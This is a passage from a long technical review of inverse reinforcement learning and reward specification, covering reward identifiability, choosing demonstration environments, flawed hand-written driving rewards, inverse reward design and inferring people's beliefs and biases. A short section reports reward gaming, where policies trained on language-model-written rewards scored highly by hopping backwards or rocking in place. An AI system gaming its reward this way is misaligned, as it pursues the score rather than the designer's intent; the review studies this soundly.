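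They tested this in a simulated grid in which wind pushes the traveller. The wind changes on its own, so the reward isn't identifiable. But after seeing experts under four wind distributions, the observer could predict behaviour under others, and further experts revealed nothing more about the reward. They also simulated a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons it doesn't control. With 400 states, full identification would need a rank of 799, and two environments gave a rank of only 552. The observer could still predict the firm's behaviour in a third environment, where the shocks to productivity were at least fifteen times as large.

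In the same model, the observer could identify the reward exactly by assuming it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: the firm's output, its remaining capital and its investment. This assumption makes up for what the observer can't learn from the environments, so the accuracy of the result depends on choosing the right quantities.

Some predictions need observations from only one environment. Suppose the café introduces an entry charge that lowers the reward for an evening there by 0.5. If two rewards differ by potential shaping, they still differ by the same shaping after we subtract the charge from both. All the rewards that fit the old behaviour therefore predict the same new behaviour, and the soft-optimal person leaves home on 42% of evenings instead of 59%. The observer has to know the size of the charge on the same scale as the other rewards, which may be difficult if the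 charge is in money.

As a rough rule, an observer who has watched people in a single environment can predict the effect of a known addition to the reward, such as a fee or a subsidy, without knowing which compatible reward is the true one, but generally can't predict the effect of a change in what actions lead to, such as a bus that stops running. A real reform can involve both kinds of change. A tax on new cars adds a charge, but it may also alter how quickly a car loses its resale value.

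### Choosing the environments

An observer who can design the environments can learn the reward much faster. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an observer who can choose any transition probabilities and then sees the policy of a person who acts optimally. The reward depends only on the state. Optimal behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of the reward, so the observer aims to identify the reward up to an additive constant and a positive factor.

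The method has two stages. In the first, the observer lets the person choose between pairs of states in which they could stay forever, and keeps the winners until only the best state is left. The observer finds the worst state in the same way. In the second stage, the person chooses between staying in some other state forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The observer repeatedly halves the range of possible values for α until the person is almost indifferent.

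Suppose home is the worst place, the café is the best, and we want to find the cinema's value relative to them. If the person is indifferent when α = 0.3, the cinema's value is 70% of the way from home's to the café's. Halving the range of possible values ten times locates the answer to within a thousandth. The observer can test every state in the same experiment, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

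I would worry about using the halving with real people, because it relies on every answer being right. A noisy chooser answers almost at random when two options are close, as they are late in the search, and a wrong answer permanently excludes the true value.

Amin and Singh think it unrealistic that an observer could control everything, so they also study an observer who must choose environments from a fixed list. Their algorithm picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining candidate rewards. They tested it on simulated mazes with 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With one maze, the best of many attempts to infer the rewards was still wrong by more than 5 for at least one square. They report that choosing a series of mazes with their algorithm was effective.

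In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh divide the reward into two parts. One part, such as wanting to stay healthy and obey the law, belongs to the person and is the same in every task. The other part, such as wanting to get coffee or drive to work, belongs to the task, and the observer knows it. This is more believable than assuming that the whole reward stays the same. But it still assumes that the total reward is the sum of the two parts, so the model doesn't fit someone who cares less about speed limits when late for work.

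They also consider what happens if the observer can't choose the tasks. In each task, a machine proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε, which counts as a mistake. The machine keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and proposes the best policy for the reward at its centre. Each demonstration cuts away half of the ellipsoid, and the machine encloses the rest in a new, smaller one. Whatever the sequence of tasks, the machine makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of unknown rewards. It may never identify the reward, but its proposals eventually stop falling short by more than ε. The bound can be large, though, at about 1,065 mistakes for ten unknown rewards and ε = 0.1.

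Villin and colleagues study the choice of environments when the demonstrations are noisy and expensive. Their expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The observer has a fixed set of environments and proceeds in two phases:

1. Use each environment in turn until the estimate of the reward is reasonably reliable.
2. Estimate how much each environment would add to what the observer knows, request demonstrations in the one that would add most, update the reward and repeat.

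One way to measure how much a new environment would reveal about the reward is to calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour there responds to small changes in the reward. The environment is informative if behaviour responds strongly to changes in the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations revealed little about. These parts also matter for transfer, because an error in them would lead to the wrong policy in that environment.

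After n rounds, the learned policy's largest shortfall across the environments in the set is at most of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects the length of the first phase but not this rate. An environment outside the set can add error from any part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations can't reduce this error.

The theory covers undiscounted tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. As we saw, a deadline provides information about the reward, so the guarantee doesn't necessarily hold for a person with an infinite horizon.

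In one experiment, Villin and colleagues simulated sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions, collected 100 demonstrations, and tested the results in 1,000 new environments. They compared their method with several others, including an earlier one by Buening and colleagues that also chooses environments. The table shows the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, for sets whose environments all differed to a similar degree and for sets in which some differed much more than others.

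| Method | Similar degree of difference | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments all differed to a similar degree, using several of them mattered much more than choosing them actively. Active choice helped more in the mixed sets, where some environments were largely redundant. Skipping the first phase worked slightly better still, although the proof depends on that phase. Villin and colleagues conclude that their first phase was longer than necessary.

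In the last two rows, a reward learned in one environment transferred poorly to new ones, where it led to worse performance than a policy that simply copied the expert. A likely explanation is that the inferred reward contained arbitrary elements that affected behaviour in the new environments but not in the original one.

In another experiment, the observer chose among 100 mazes with rewards at three goals. With active choice and no first phase, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. When choosing actively, it often selected mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wandered at random, which showed that no square within reach was better than another.

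The experts in all these experiments were simulated, and the researchers gave them the same reward in every environment. The experiments therefore test how well an observer can recover a stable reward, but not how stable people's rewards are. A person stuck in a maze with no way out might get annoyed and give up rather than keep wandering. An observer who assumed an unchanged reward would treat this as evidence of what the person had wanted all along.

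## When can the reward be specified in advance, and how can the specification be wrong?

An observer who can't watch the person in another environment can specify the reward in advance instead. How much we should trust that reward depends on where its numbers came from.

In a game, an observer can take the reward from the rules. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, contrast games such as Go, where people can easily define a reward, with driving, where they may struggle. But a chess player may care less about winning than about getting home, playing a brilliant move or letting a child win. The observer can check this in positions where these goals call for different moves. A player who accepts a draw late at night in a winning position, or tries a risky sacrifice in front of spectators, may not be maximising a reward of 1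 for a win and 0 for a draw. One such move could be a mistake, so the observer needs several, preferably in positions simple enough for the player to see the win.

An experimenter can create a reward by paying people. Suppose the person in the café example receives 1 for each evening at home, 2 for each evening at the café and nothing for walking, and that twice the money counts twice as much to them. If only the payment matters, doubling every payment can't change an optimal person's choice. But suppose the walk also causes discomfort, with a reward of −10. At γ = 0.9, going is worth 18 − 10 = 8 and never leaving is worth 10, so they stay. With double payments, going is worth 36 − 10 = 26 and never leaving is worth 20, so they go. The change shows that they care about something besides the payment.

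Other motives need different tests. If participants take more care when they have to stay for the full session, they were giving up payment to leave early. If they choose differently when nobody is watching, they may have wanted to look competent. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) paid participants $40 for an hour's work, plus $10 for a top-ten result. Participants had to think aloud while an experimenter took notes. Someone who had given up on the bonus had no financial reason to keep trying, but may still have wanted to impress the experimenter.

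If the experimenter only gives an instruction, the observer can change the instruction and see whether the behaviour changes too. A designer's guess about what people want has the weakest support. It may fit everything the person has done so far, so the observer has to test it in a situation where a rival guess predicts different behaviour.

### Choosing γ for a written reward

A reward defines a task only together with γ. Suppose an observer uses the chess reward with γ = 0.99 per move. A certain win in 60 moves is then worth 0.55, while an 85% chance of winning in ten moves, with a loss otherwise, is worth 0.63. The model predicts that the player prefers the gamble. It also predicts that a losing player prolongs the game, because a later loss is discounted more, whereas many real players resign. Since chess games end, the observer can avoid both predictions by setting γ to 1.

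The café example has a similar problem. Suppose the observer thinks the person enjoys the walk to the café and gives it a reward of 5, leaving the other rewards unchanged. At γ = 0.6, going to the café and staying there is worth 8, while walking back and forth forever is worth 7.8. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth 23 and walking back and forth is worth 26.3. With the same four rewards, the better plan is therefore to stay at the café if γ is below two thirds and to keep walking back and forth if it is above.

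Booth and colleagues measured how much the choice of γ matters in a simulated task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Each reward assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents achieved the goal during training.

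The rankings at different discount factors were almost unrelated. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.07 between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, and 0.04 between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5. We can't attribute all of this to a change in the task, because changing the learning rate, which leaves the task the same, gave a correlation of only 0.11. Much of the disagreement probably reflects how quickly the algorithm learned from each reward, and we can learn little from that about a person who already knows what to do.

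### How hand-written rewards fail

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed the rewards in 19 publications on teaching cars to drive and examined ten of them in detail. They devised eight checks, one of which compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. People would agree that staying parked is better. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher.

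It's easy to set the penalty for a crash too low. Suppose a reward gives 1 per kilometre and subtracts 4 for a collision. A car that crashes halfway through a ten-kilometre trip then scores 5 − 4 = 1, while a parked car scores 0. If the penalty is 1,000, the parked car scores higher, but driving is still better than staying parked for any car that averages more than 1,000 kilometres between crashes. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for nine published rewards. Even under the strictest, driving was better than staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.

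One defence of small penalties is that a learning algorithm that still drives badly may learn to stop moving if the penalty is large. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value. The defence doesn't apply when an observer uses such a reward to model a human driver, because the driver can already drive.

At least 13 of the 19 rewards also included hints about how to drive, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a driver from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Potential shaping would have left the best policy unchanged, but in the eight of these papers they examined closely, Knox and colleagues found no discussion of whether the hints changed it. In the café example, adding 5 for the walk out safely requires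 subtracting 5.56 for the walk home and 0.56 for each evening at the café, which removes the gain from walking in circles.

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. Booth and colleagues studied this process by asking 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward for Hungry Thirsty. They then computed the best policy for each participant's reward and γ, so an unlucky training run couldn't affect the result. For 53% of participants, this policy failed at the real task in at least one arrangement of the food and water.

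Participants' main mistake was to rate how good each situation seemed without considering how rewards add up, and 83% made a comment that showed this. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stand by the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at almost every step, even though each number looks sensible on its own. An observer who rates a person's situations one at a time could easily make the same mistake.

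Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess had overfitted, meaning that they had tried and rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure may be too high, because each participant had rejected several rewards and counted as overfitting if any one of them did much better with any of the three algorithms. The participants were mostly students working for an hour on a single task. The 53% figure is more convincing because it comes from comparing best policies directly.

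Language models can now write and revise rewards, but someone still has to decide what counts as success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested such systems on simulated robots, including a humanoid that was supposed to walk or crawl. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much reward. There were only two raters, who had both co-written the paper, but few people would consider hopping backwards a normal way to walk.

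*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from the eight checks, and noted that some of these are impractical to do by hand. A designer can't list every situation in which a reward might fail.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

In the experiment by Booth and colleagues, 25 of the 30 rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for this kind of error. The method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and assumes only that this reward leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind.

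Suppose a designer writes a reward for an assistant that plans the person's evenings. The assistant wants to know the true reward r, given the written reward w. For each reward the designer could have written, it works out the best plan in the original environment and how much that plan would be worth under r. The likelihood is

P(w|r) = exp(β × value under r of the plan that w produces) / Z(r)

where β measures how reliable the designer is, and Z(r) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives

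P(r|w) ∝ P(w|r) P(r)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a fixed number of steps and no discounting, but their method also works for the café example with γ = 0.9. Suppose the true reward is either 1 for home and 2 for the café, or the reverse, and the designer could have written either one. The first reward leads to leaving home at once, and the second to never leaving. If the first is true, leaving is worth 18 and staying is worth 10. If the second is true, leaving is worth 9 and staying is worth 20. With β = 0.1, the designer writes the first reward with probability 0.69 when it is true and 0.25 when it is false. If both were equally likely beforehand, then once the designer has written the first, the probability that it is true is 73%.

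Z(r) prevents the assistant from favouring a candidate reward just because every plan is worth a lot under it. But computing Z(r) requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore either use a sample of rewards or treat the plan as a set of demonstrations and apply maximum entropy IRL. The second method treats a more reliable designer as having given more demonstrations.

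Now suppose a bar opens that the designer never considered. An evening there might be worth −1 or 6, with both values equally likely beforehand. Both lead to the same behaviour in a world without a bar, so the designer was equally likely to write this reward in either case, and the two values remain equally likely. This is true even if the designer's code happens to give the bar a number.

If the assistant maximises the expected reward, it sends the person to the bar, because the bar's expected reward is 2.5, the average of −1 and 6, and the café is worth 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prefer to maximise the reward in the worst case. The assistant then chooses the café, because the bar's worst case is −1 and the café is worth 2.

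Worst-case planning needs a reference point. Subtracting 10 from every reward in the second candidate wouldn't change anyone's behaviour, but it would make the café worth −8 and the bar −4. The café would then have the lower worst case, and the assistant would choose the bar. To avoid this, the assistant can measure every reward relative to a familiar outcome. Relative to an evening at the café, the café is worth 0 and the bar is worth −3 or 4, whatever constant we add, so the assistant chooses the café again.

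Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids in which a robot had to reach a target. The original grid was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the new one also had 5% lava, which the written reward didn't penalise. In the harder versions, the robot had no direct signal for lava and saw only 50 numbers that varied with the terrain. The robot that inferred the true reward and planned cautiously entered the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. Both robots did worse when they first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, since they could mistake lava for the target.

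No human designers took part, so the experiment can't show whether people's errors fit the likelihood. The results of Booth and colleagues partly support it. Most of their participants wrote rewards that worked in the easy cases, as the method assumes, but five of the 30 did not. Many participants also made the same mistake, whereas the likelihood treats each designer's errors as independent noise. The method can also fail if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. And a cautious assistant will never take the person to the bar, even if an evening there is worth 6.

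### Asking the person

The assistant could ask about the bar. Reddy and colleagues developed a method that generates possible behaviour for a user to label, step by step, as good, unsafe or neutral. It searches for behaviour on which its current reward estimates disagree, behaviour predicted to be very good or very bad, and behaviour unlike any the user has already labelled. The examples predicted to be very good help catch mistakes, because the user can point out that one is terrible before anyone acts on it.

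The experiment used a simulated navigation task with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite one. The agent started near the goal in training and near the trap in the test. The method learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that used labels only for behaviour from the training environment failed in 75% of tests. But the simulated users always gave the correct label, and only the starting point changed between training and test.

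An observer who has only seen how a person behaves when the trip to the café is reliable cannot infer the reward for a failed trip. Instead of waiting for the trip to fail, the observer can ask the person to compare a failed trip with other evenings, though people may misjudge how they would feel about something that has never happened to them.

The observer also has to know whether the person is rating rewards or action values. A person asked to rate setting out for the café might answer 0, because the walk is dull, or 18, because of where it leads. If the person reports action values and the observer enters them as rewards, the gap between going and staying at home grows from 0.8 to 2.6. With σ = 1, the observer would then predict that a Boltzmann-rational person leaves home on 93% of evenings instead of 69%.

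*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) combines demonstrations with comparisons. A person demonstrating how to carry a cup of coffee may keep it upright but forget about its distance from a bystander. The robot tries to detect which features the person neglected, discards what it inferred about them, and asks the person to choose between pairs of movements that differ in those features. In simulations, this method did 13.0% better than the standard one after five questions and 11.3% better after ten.

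They also ran a study with 12 people, in which the robot could say which feature it was unsure about. Both the targeted questions and the explanations helped it recover the reward. But the researchers had assigned participants a reward to aim for, and they measured success against it. One participant "liked balancing" the features personally, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature the robot mentioned. The study therefore shows that people can convey an assigned goal, which is easier to check than whether they can convey their own.

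### Comparing learned and specified rewards

For a chess game or a well-paid experiment, a specified reward is usually the better choice, because the observer doesn't need a model of behaviour to obtain it. In everyday life, a designer rarely has such good grounds for specifying a reward, so people's behaviour is better evidence than the designer's guess. Many models use both sources. For example, an economist may assume the reward for one action, called the anchor action, and learn the rest from behaviour.

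A learned reward also becomes a specified one if the observer takes it to a new environment and stops revising it. It then needs the same checks as a reward that someone wrote down, and the observer must keep track of the γ used to infer it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* suggests that learned rewards are perhaps best seen as aids to learning a policy, not as specifications to optimise. This seems right for a single best estimate, but the observer can also keep the uncertainty around that estimate.

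In the earlier example of the unreliable trip, an optimal person sets out if a failed trip is worth more than 0.58 to them. An observer who thinks any value between −1 and 1 is equally likely gives a 21% chance that the person sets out. An observer who fixes the value at the average, 0, is certain that the person will stay at home. If the person then goes out, the first observer learns that they enjoy the walk more than expected. The second has ruled that out and must find another explanation, such as a mistaken belief about how often the trip succeeds.

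## What can be learned about a person whose reward is known?

What a person does depends on their reward, their beliefs about the environment and how they plan. An observer who infers the reward has to assume something about the person's beliefs and planning. An observer who already knows the reward, for example because the person is playing a game for points, can instead use the same behaviour to learn about those beliefs and that planning. The discount factor γ is part of how a person plans, and we have seen how an observer can estimate it when the reward is known.

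### Why the observer must fix something

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows a person's policy perfectly but assumes nothing about how the person plans. They call any rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner, and they look for pairs of planner and reward that would produce the observed policy. In the café example, the person leaves home at once and then stays at the café. At least four pairs explain this:

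| Planner | Stay at home | Go to the café | Stay at the café | Return home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: chooses the best plan | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: chooses the worst plan | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Greedy: considers only the present step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The anti-rational person dislikes the café even more than home and always does what is worst for them. The greedy person gets a reward for doing whatever they do, and the indifferent person acts out of habit. Every possible reward fits the behaviour, because the planner might produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

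These explanations call for very different help. If the anti-rational row is correct, every evening in either place is unpleasant, and the best advice is to walk back and forth forever. An adviser can't avoid the problem by compromising. Starting from home, the best plan under the rational row's reward is worth 18 and the worst is worth 0. A plan worth v falls short by 18 − v if that reward is correct, and by v if the reversed reward is correct. The two shortfalls add up to 18, so at least one of them is 9 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general theorem, proved by Everitt and colleagues in 2017, that whatever the adviser does, some reward makes the shortfall at least half as large as it could possibly be.

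A second environment helped the observer narrow down the reward when the rule of behaviour was known, but it doesn't help here. If the trip to the café becomes unreliable, a rational person with the original reward starts staying at home, and so does an anti-rational person with the reversed reward.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

It is natural to reply that the rational row is the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has two steps:

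1. Take a program that describes the true planner and reward. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns it into a program for the policy, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the true pair.
2. Take a program for the policy. Adding a short instruction to give 1 for whatever the policy does, and 0 for anything else, turns it into a program for the greedy pair. The indifferent pair is just as easy to produce.

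The greedy and indifferent pairs, like any other pair that fits, are therefore at most slightly more complex than the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character name, but they argue that in any reasonable language the extra instructions are short.

A slight difference in complexity can still matter a lot. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so if the greedy pair needed ten more bits than the true pair, the prior would favour the truth by 1,024 to 1. To conclude that simplicity favours the wrong pairs, we also need to show that the true pair is clearly more complex than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and their argument is plausible but not a proof. They point out that a full account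 of someone's biases would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds when somebody argues with them, so an account of a person's biases has to settle questions that the policy leaves open.

The reversed reward problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. An instruction to minimise is about as short as an instruction to maximise, so simplicity gives the observer almost no reason to prefer a reward to its opposite.

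Armstrong and Mindermann also respond to some proposed fixes. One is to count a program's running time as well as its length, but the indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy itself. Another is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This requirement excludes the greedy and indifferent pairs in their pure form, but an observer could still use one in half of the states and the other in the rest. It also doesn't exclude the anti-rational pair, whose planner and reward are as complex as the originals.

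A more promising idea is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a hand that only one possible hand can beat. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the odds that he probably doesn't have the winning hand. Or she may want him to win, because she is attracted to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have it. If we could read her reasoning as a computer program, we could see whether it used the odds or Bob's confidence. But we would have to know what each part of the program represented, which is much harder with a brain.

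Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, which behaviour alone can't supply. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Knowing the reward is especially useful. If we know that the person gets 2 for an evening at the café and 1 for an evening at home, we can rule out the anti-rational row. We can't rule out habit, because a planner that ignores the reward produces the same behaviour under any reward. To rule it out, we have to change the reward and see whether the behaviour changes.

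### What the person believes

Suppose the trip to the café always succeeds, and the observer knows that the person is soft-optimal with γ = 0.9 and σ = 1. Someone who knows that the trip always succeeds sets out on 59% of evenings. If this person sets out on only 33%, the observer can infer that they think the trip succeeds about 5% of the time. A person who thinks that half of all trips succeed is much harder to distinguish from someone who knows the truth. They set out on 53% of evenings, so the observer would need to see several hundred evenings at home to tell the two apart.

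Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a general method for this. The observer can't learn the person's beliefs by recording what happens after each action, because the person may have expected something else. Instead, the method fits the believed transition probabilities to the person's choices in several tasks with known rewards. It assumes that the person holds the same beliefs in every task and is soft-optimal given those beliefs. The algorithm looks for beliefs, and for soft action values Q_i in each task i, that minimise

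−Σ log π_i(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s,a)²

The sum of logarithms runs over the observed choices, and π_i is the softmax policy for Q_i. The term δ_i(s,a) is the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, with the believed probabilities in place of the true ones. The constant ρ sets the weight of these gaps. The total is therefore small if the values make the observed choices likely and also follow from the known reward and the beliefs.

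The method needs several tasks because an observer with only one could explain any action by supposing that the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. If the goal moves from task to task, the observer has to explain actions aimed at different places with the same belief. Reddy and colleagues also try restricting the possible beliefs, so that the person may confuse one action with another but never expects an outcome that no action could produce.

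Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people. In a grid of 49 squares, one simulated person had mixed up the arrow keys, so that pressing "left" might move them down. IRL failed to recover this person's reward when it assumed their beliefs about the keys were correct, but succeeded when it used the beliefs fitted on earlier tasks. An algorithm that estimated the reward and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, which Reddy and colleagues connect with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Reddy and colleagues' own method could in principle work without known rewards, but they found that this usually made the person's actual beliefs too hard to learn.

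Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine landing sites served as separate tasks. Each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, since one aim of the study was to test whether the fitted beliefs were good enough to help. When the player pressed a key in the assisted rounds, the computer used the fitted beliefs to work out where the player expected the craft to go, then took the action that would actually bring it closest to that position.

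The players behaved as if the game ran more slowly than it did. With help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also took 84 actions a minute instead of 18, while the craft's average speed fell by 30%. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This is good evidence that the fitted model was useful, but weaker evidence that the players held the beliefs inferred from their play. Someone who understands the game but reacts slowly may play much like someone who thinks the game is slower than it is. The help also slowed the craft, which would probably have made the game easier for anyone. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know how the world works but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. They tested the inference of unknown rewards only on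 simulated people.

The café example also shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from planning, even with a known reward. Suppose an experimenter pays an optimal person 1 for each evening at home, x for each evening at the café and nothing for walking. The person believes that each trip succeeds with probability p. Setting out every evening until they arrive is worth γpx/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γp)], and never leaving is worth 1/(1 − γ), so they leave home if

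x > 1 + (1 − γ)/(γp)

By raising x until the person leaves, the experimenter learns the value of (1 − γ)/(γp), but not γ or p separately. An impatient person with γ = 0.4 who knows that the trip always succeeds will leave once x is above 2.5. A patient person with γ = 0.9 who thinks it succeeds 7.4% of the time will leave at the same point. To tell these two people apart, the experimenter could offer a choice between a prize if the next trip succeeds and an equal prize if it fails. Both prizes would come at the same time, so patience wouldn't affect the choice.

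### How the person plans

An observer who knows the reward in enough tasks could try to learn the whole planner, and then use it to infer rewards in new tasks. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a neural network. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that the learned planner had only a very limited advantage over assuming that the person was Boltzmann-rational. Shah and colleagues attributed the small advantage to the network, which was more brittle than exact planning.

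Chan and colleagues therefore asked how much an observer would gain from a perfect model of the person's biases. They produced biased planners by changing one part of Bellman's equation at a time:

| Bias | Change to the equation |
| --- | --- |
| Noise | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum |
| Misjudged control | Raise each transition probability to the power n, then rescale |
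| Optimism or pessimism | Give more weight to good outcomes, or to bad ones |
| Loss aversion | Shrink large gains and losses, and give losses a different weight |
| Focus on peaks | Care about the largest reward instead of the sum |
| Short-sightedness | Lower γ, plan only a few steps ahead or discount hyperbolically |

One study simulated people with various biases in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. An observer who knew exactly how each person planned had to infer which of 64 possible rewards that person had. After 30 steps, the observer inferred the reward better from a biased person than from a fully rational one for at least one setting of every kind of bias except loss aversion, and optimism gave the best results.

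Two people in the café example, one far-sighted (γ = 0.9) and one short-sighted (γ = 0.4), show how this happens. Suppose the observer knows that the café is worth 2 and moving is worth 0, and wants to know whether home is worth 0.5 or 1. The far-sighted person leaves home in either case, so their choice doesn't help the observer tell which value is correct. The short-sighted person's choice does, because they leave if home is worth 0.5 and stay if it is worth 1. If the observer instead wanted to know whether home is worth 1 or 1.9, the short-sighted person would stay in both cases and only the far-sighted person's choice would be informative.

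So which person reveals more depends on the rewards the observer is trying to tell apart. Chan and colleagues conclude that irrationality fundamentally helps reward inference. This seems too strong, because their statistical comparison used the best setting of each bias, and many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

They found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. An observer who guessed among the four would have an average log loss (a measure of error) of log 4, or 1.386. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer did hardly any better, at 1.383, because the driver merged between two other cars whatever the reward was. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.690, because this driver would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merge otherwise.

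When Chan and colleagues treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, the inferred reward was sometimes less accurate than the observer's initial guess. A roughly correct model of the bias often avoided this, even when the observer knew the kind of bias but not its strength, or mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another. This is encouraging because an observer is more likely to know that someone is short-sighted than exactly how short-sighted they are.

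All the people in these experiments were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that they couldn't have measured the accuracy of inference from real people without knowing what those people wanted. They also suggest teaching people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. This might work for a simple task, but the robot would need an accurate model of how people pretend to be short-sighted.

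### Predicting people from near-optimal play

A game with a clear objective partly avoids this problem, because researchers can test a model of planning on real people without inferring their rewards. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if a model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, an observer can't use it to recover the correct reward when it isn't. They tested several models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible.

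Two of the models predicted the players' next actions no better than chance in any of the three kitchens. One was a near-optimal policy that a computer had learned by playing with copies of itself. The other was the maximum-entropy policy, which adds noise to good play. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such models to infer rewards, although part of the difficulty may be specific to Overcooked, where a player also needs to predict what their partner will do in order to plan well.

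Laidlaw and Dragan's own model assumes that the person has settled on a policy, and that better policies are more likely:

P(π) ∝ exp(J(π)/σ)

Here J(π) is the policy's expected discounted reward. The observer starts with these probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule as the person acts. Suppose the person at home might leave at once, never leave, or toss a coin each evening to decide whether to leave. With γ = 0.9, J is 18, 10 and 17.3 for these policies. At σ = 10, the model gives a 62% chance that the person leaves on the first evening. If they stay in, the chance that they leave the next evening falls to 25%, and after three evenings at home it is 10%. A Boltzmann-rational model would make the same prediction every evening.

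Overcooked has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution with a neural network. They used only the kitchen and the reward, without recordings of people. The model adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes and predicted real players' actions nearly as well as a model trained on many recordings of other people.

They also trained computer partners to cooperate with people, but tested them only with a simulated player. Partners trained with the new model did better than those trained with the maximum-entropy policy. Surprisingly, letting a partner remember the player's earlier actions made little difference. The improvement may therefore have come from training with a variety of plausible players rather than from adapting to each player.

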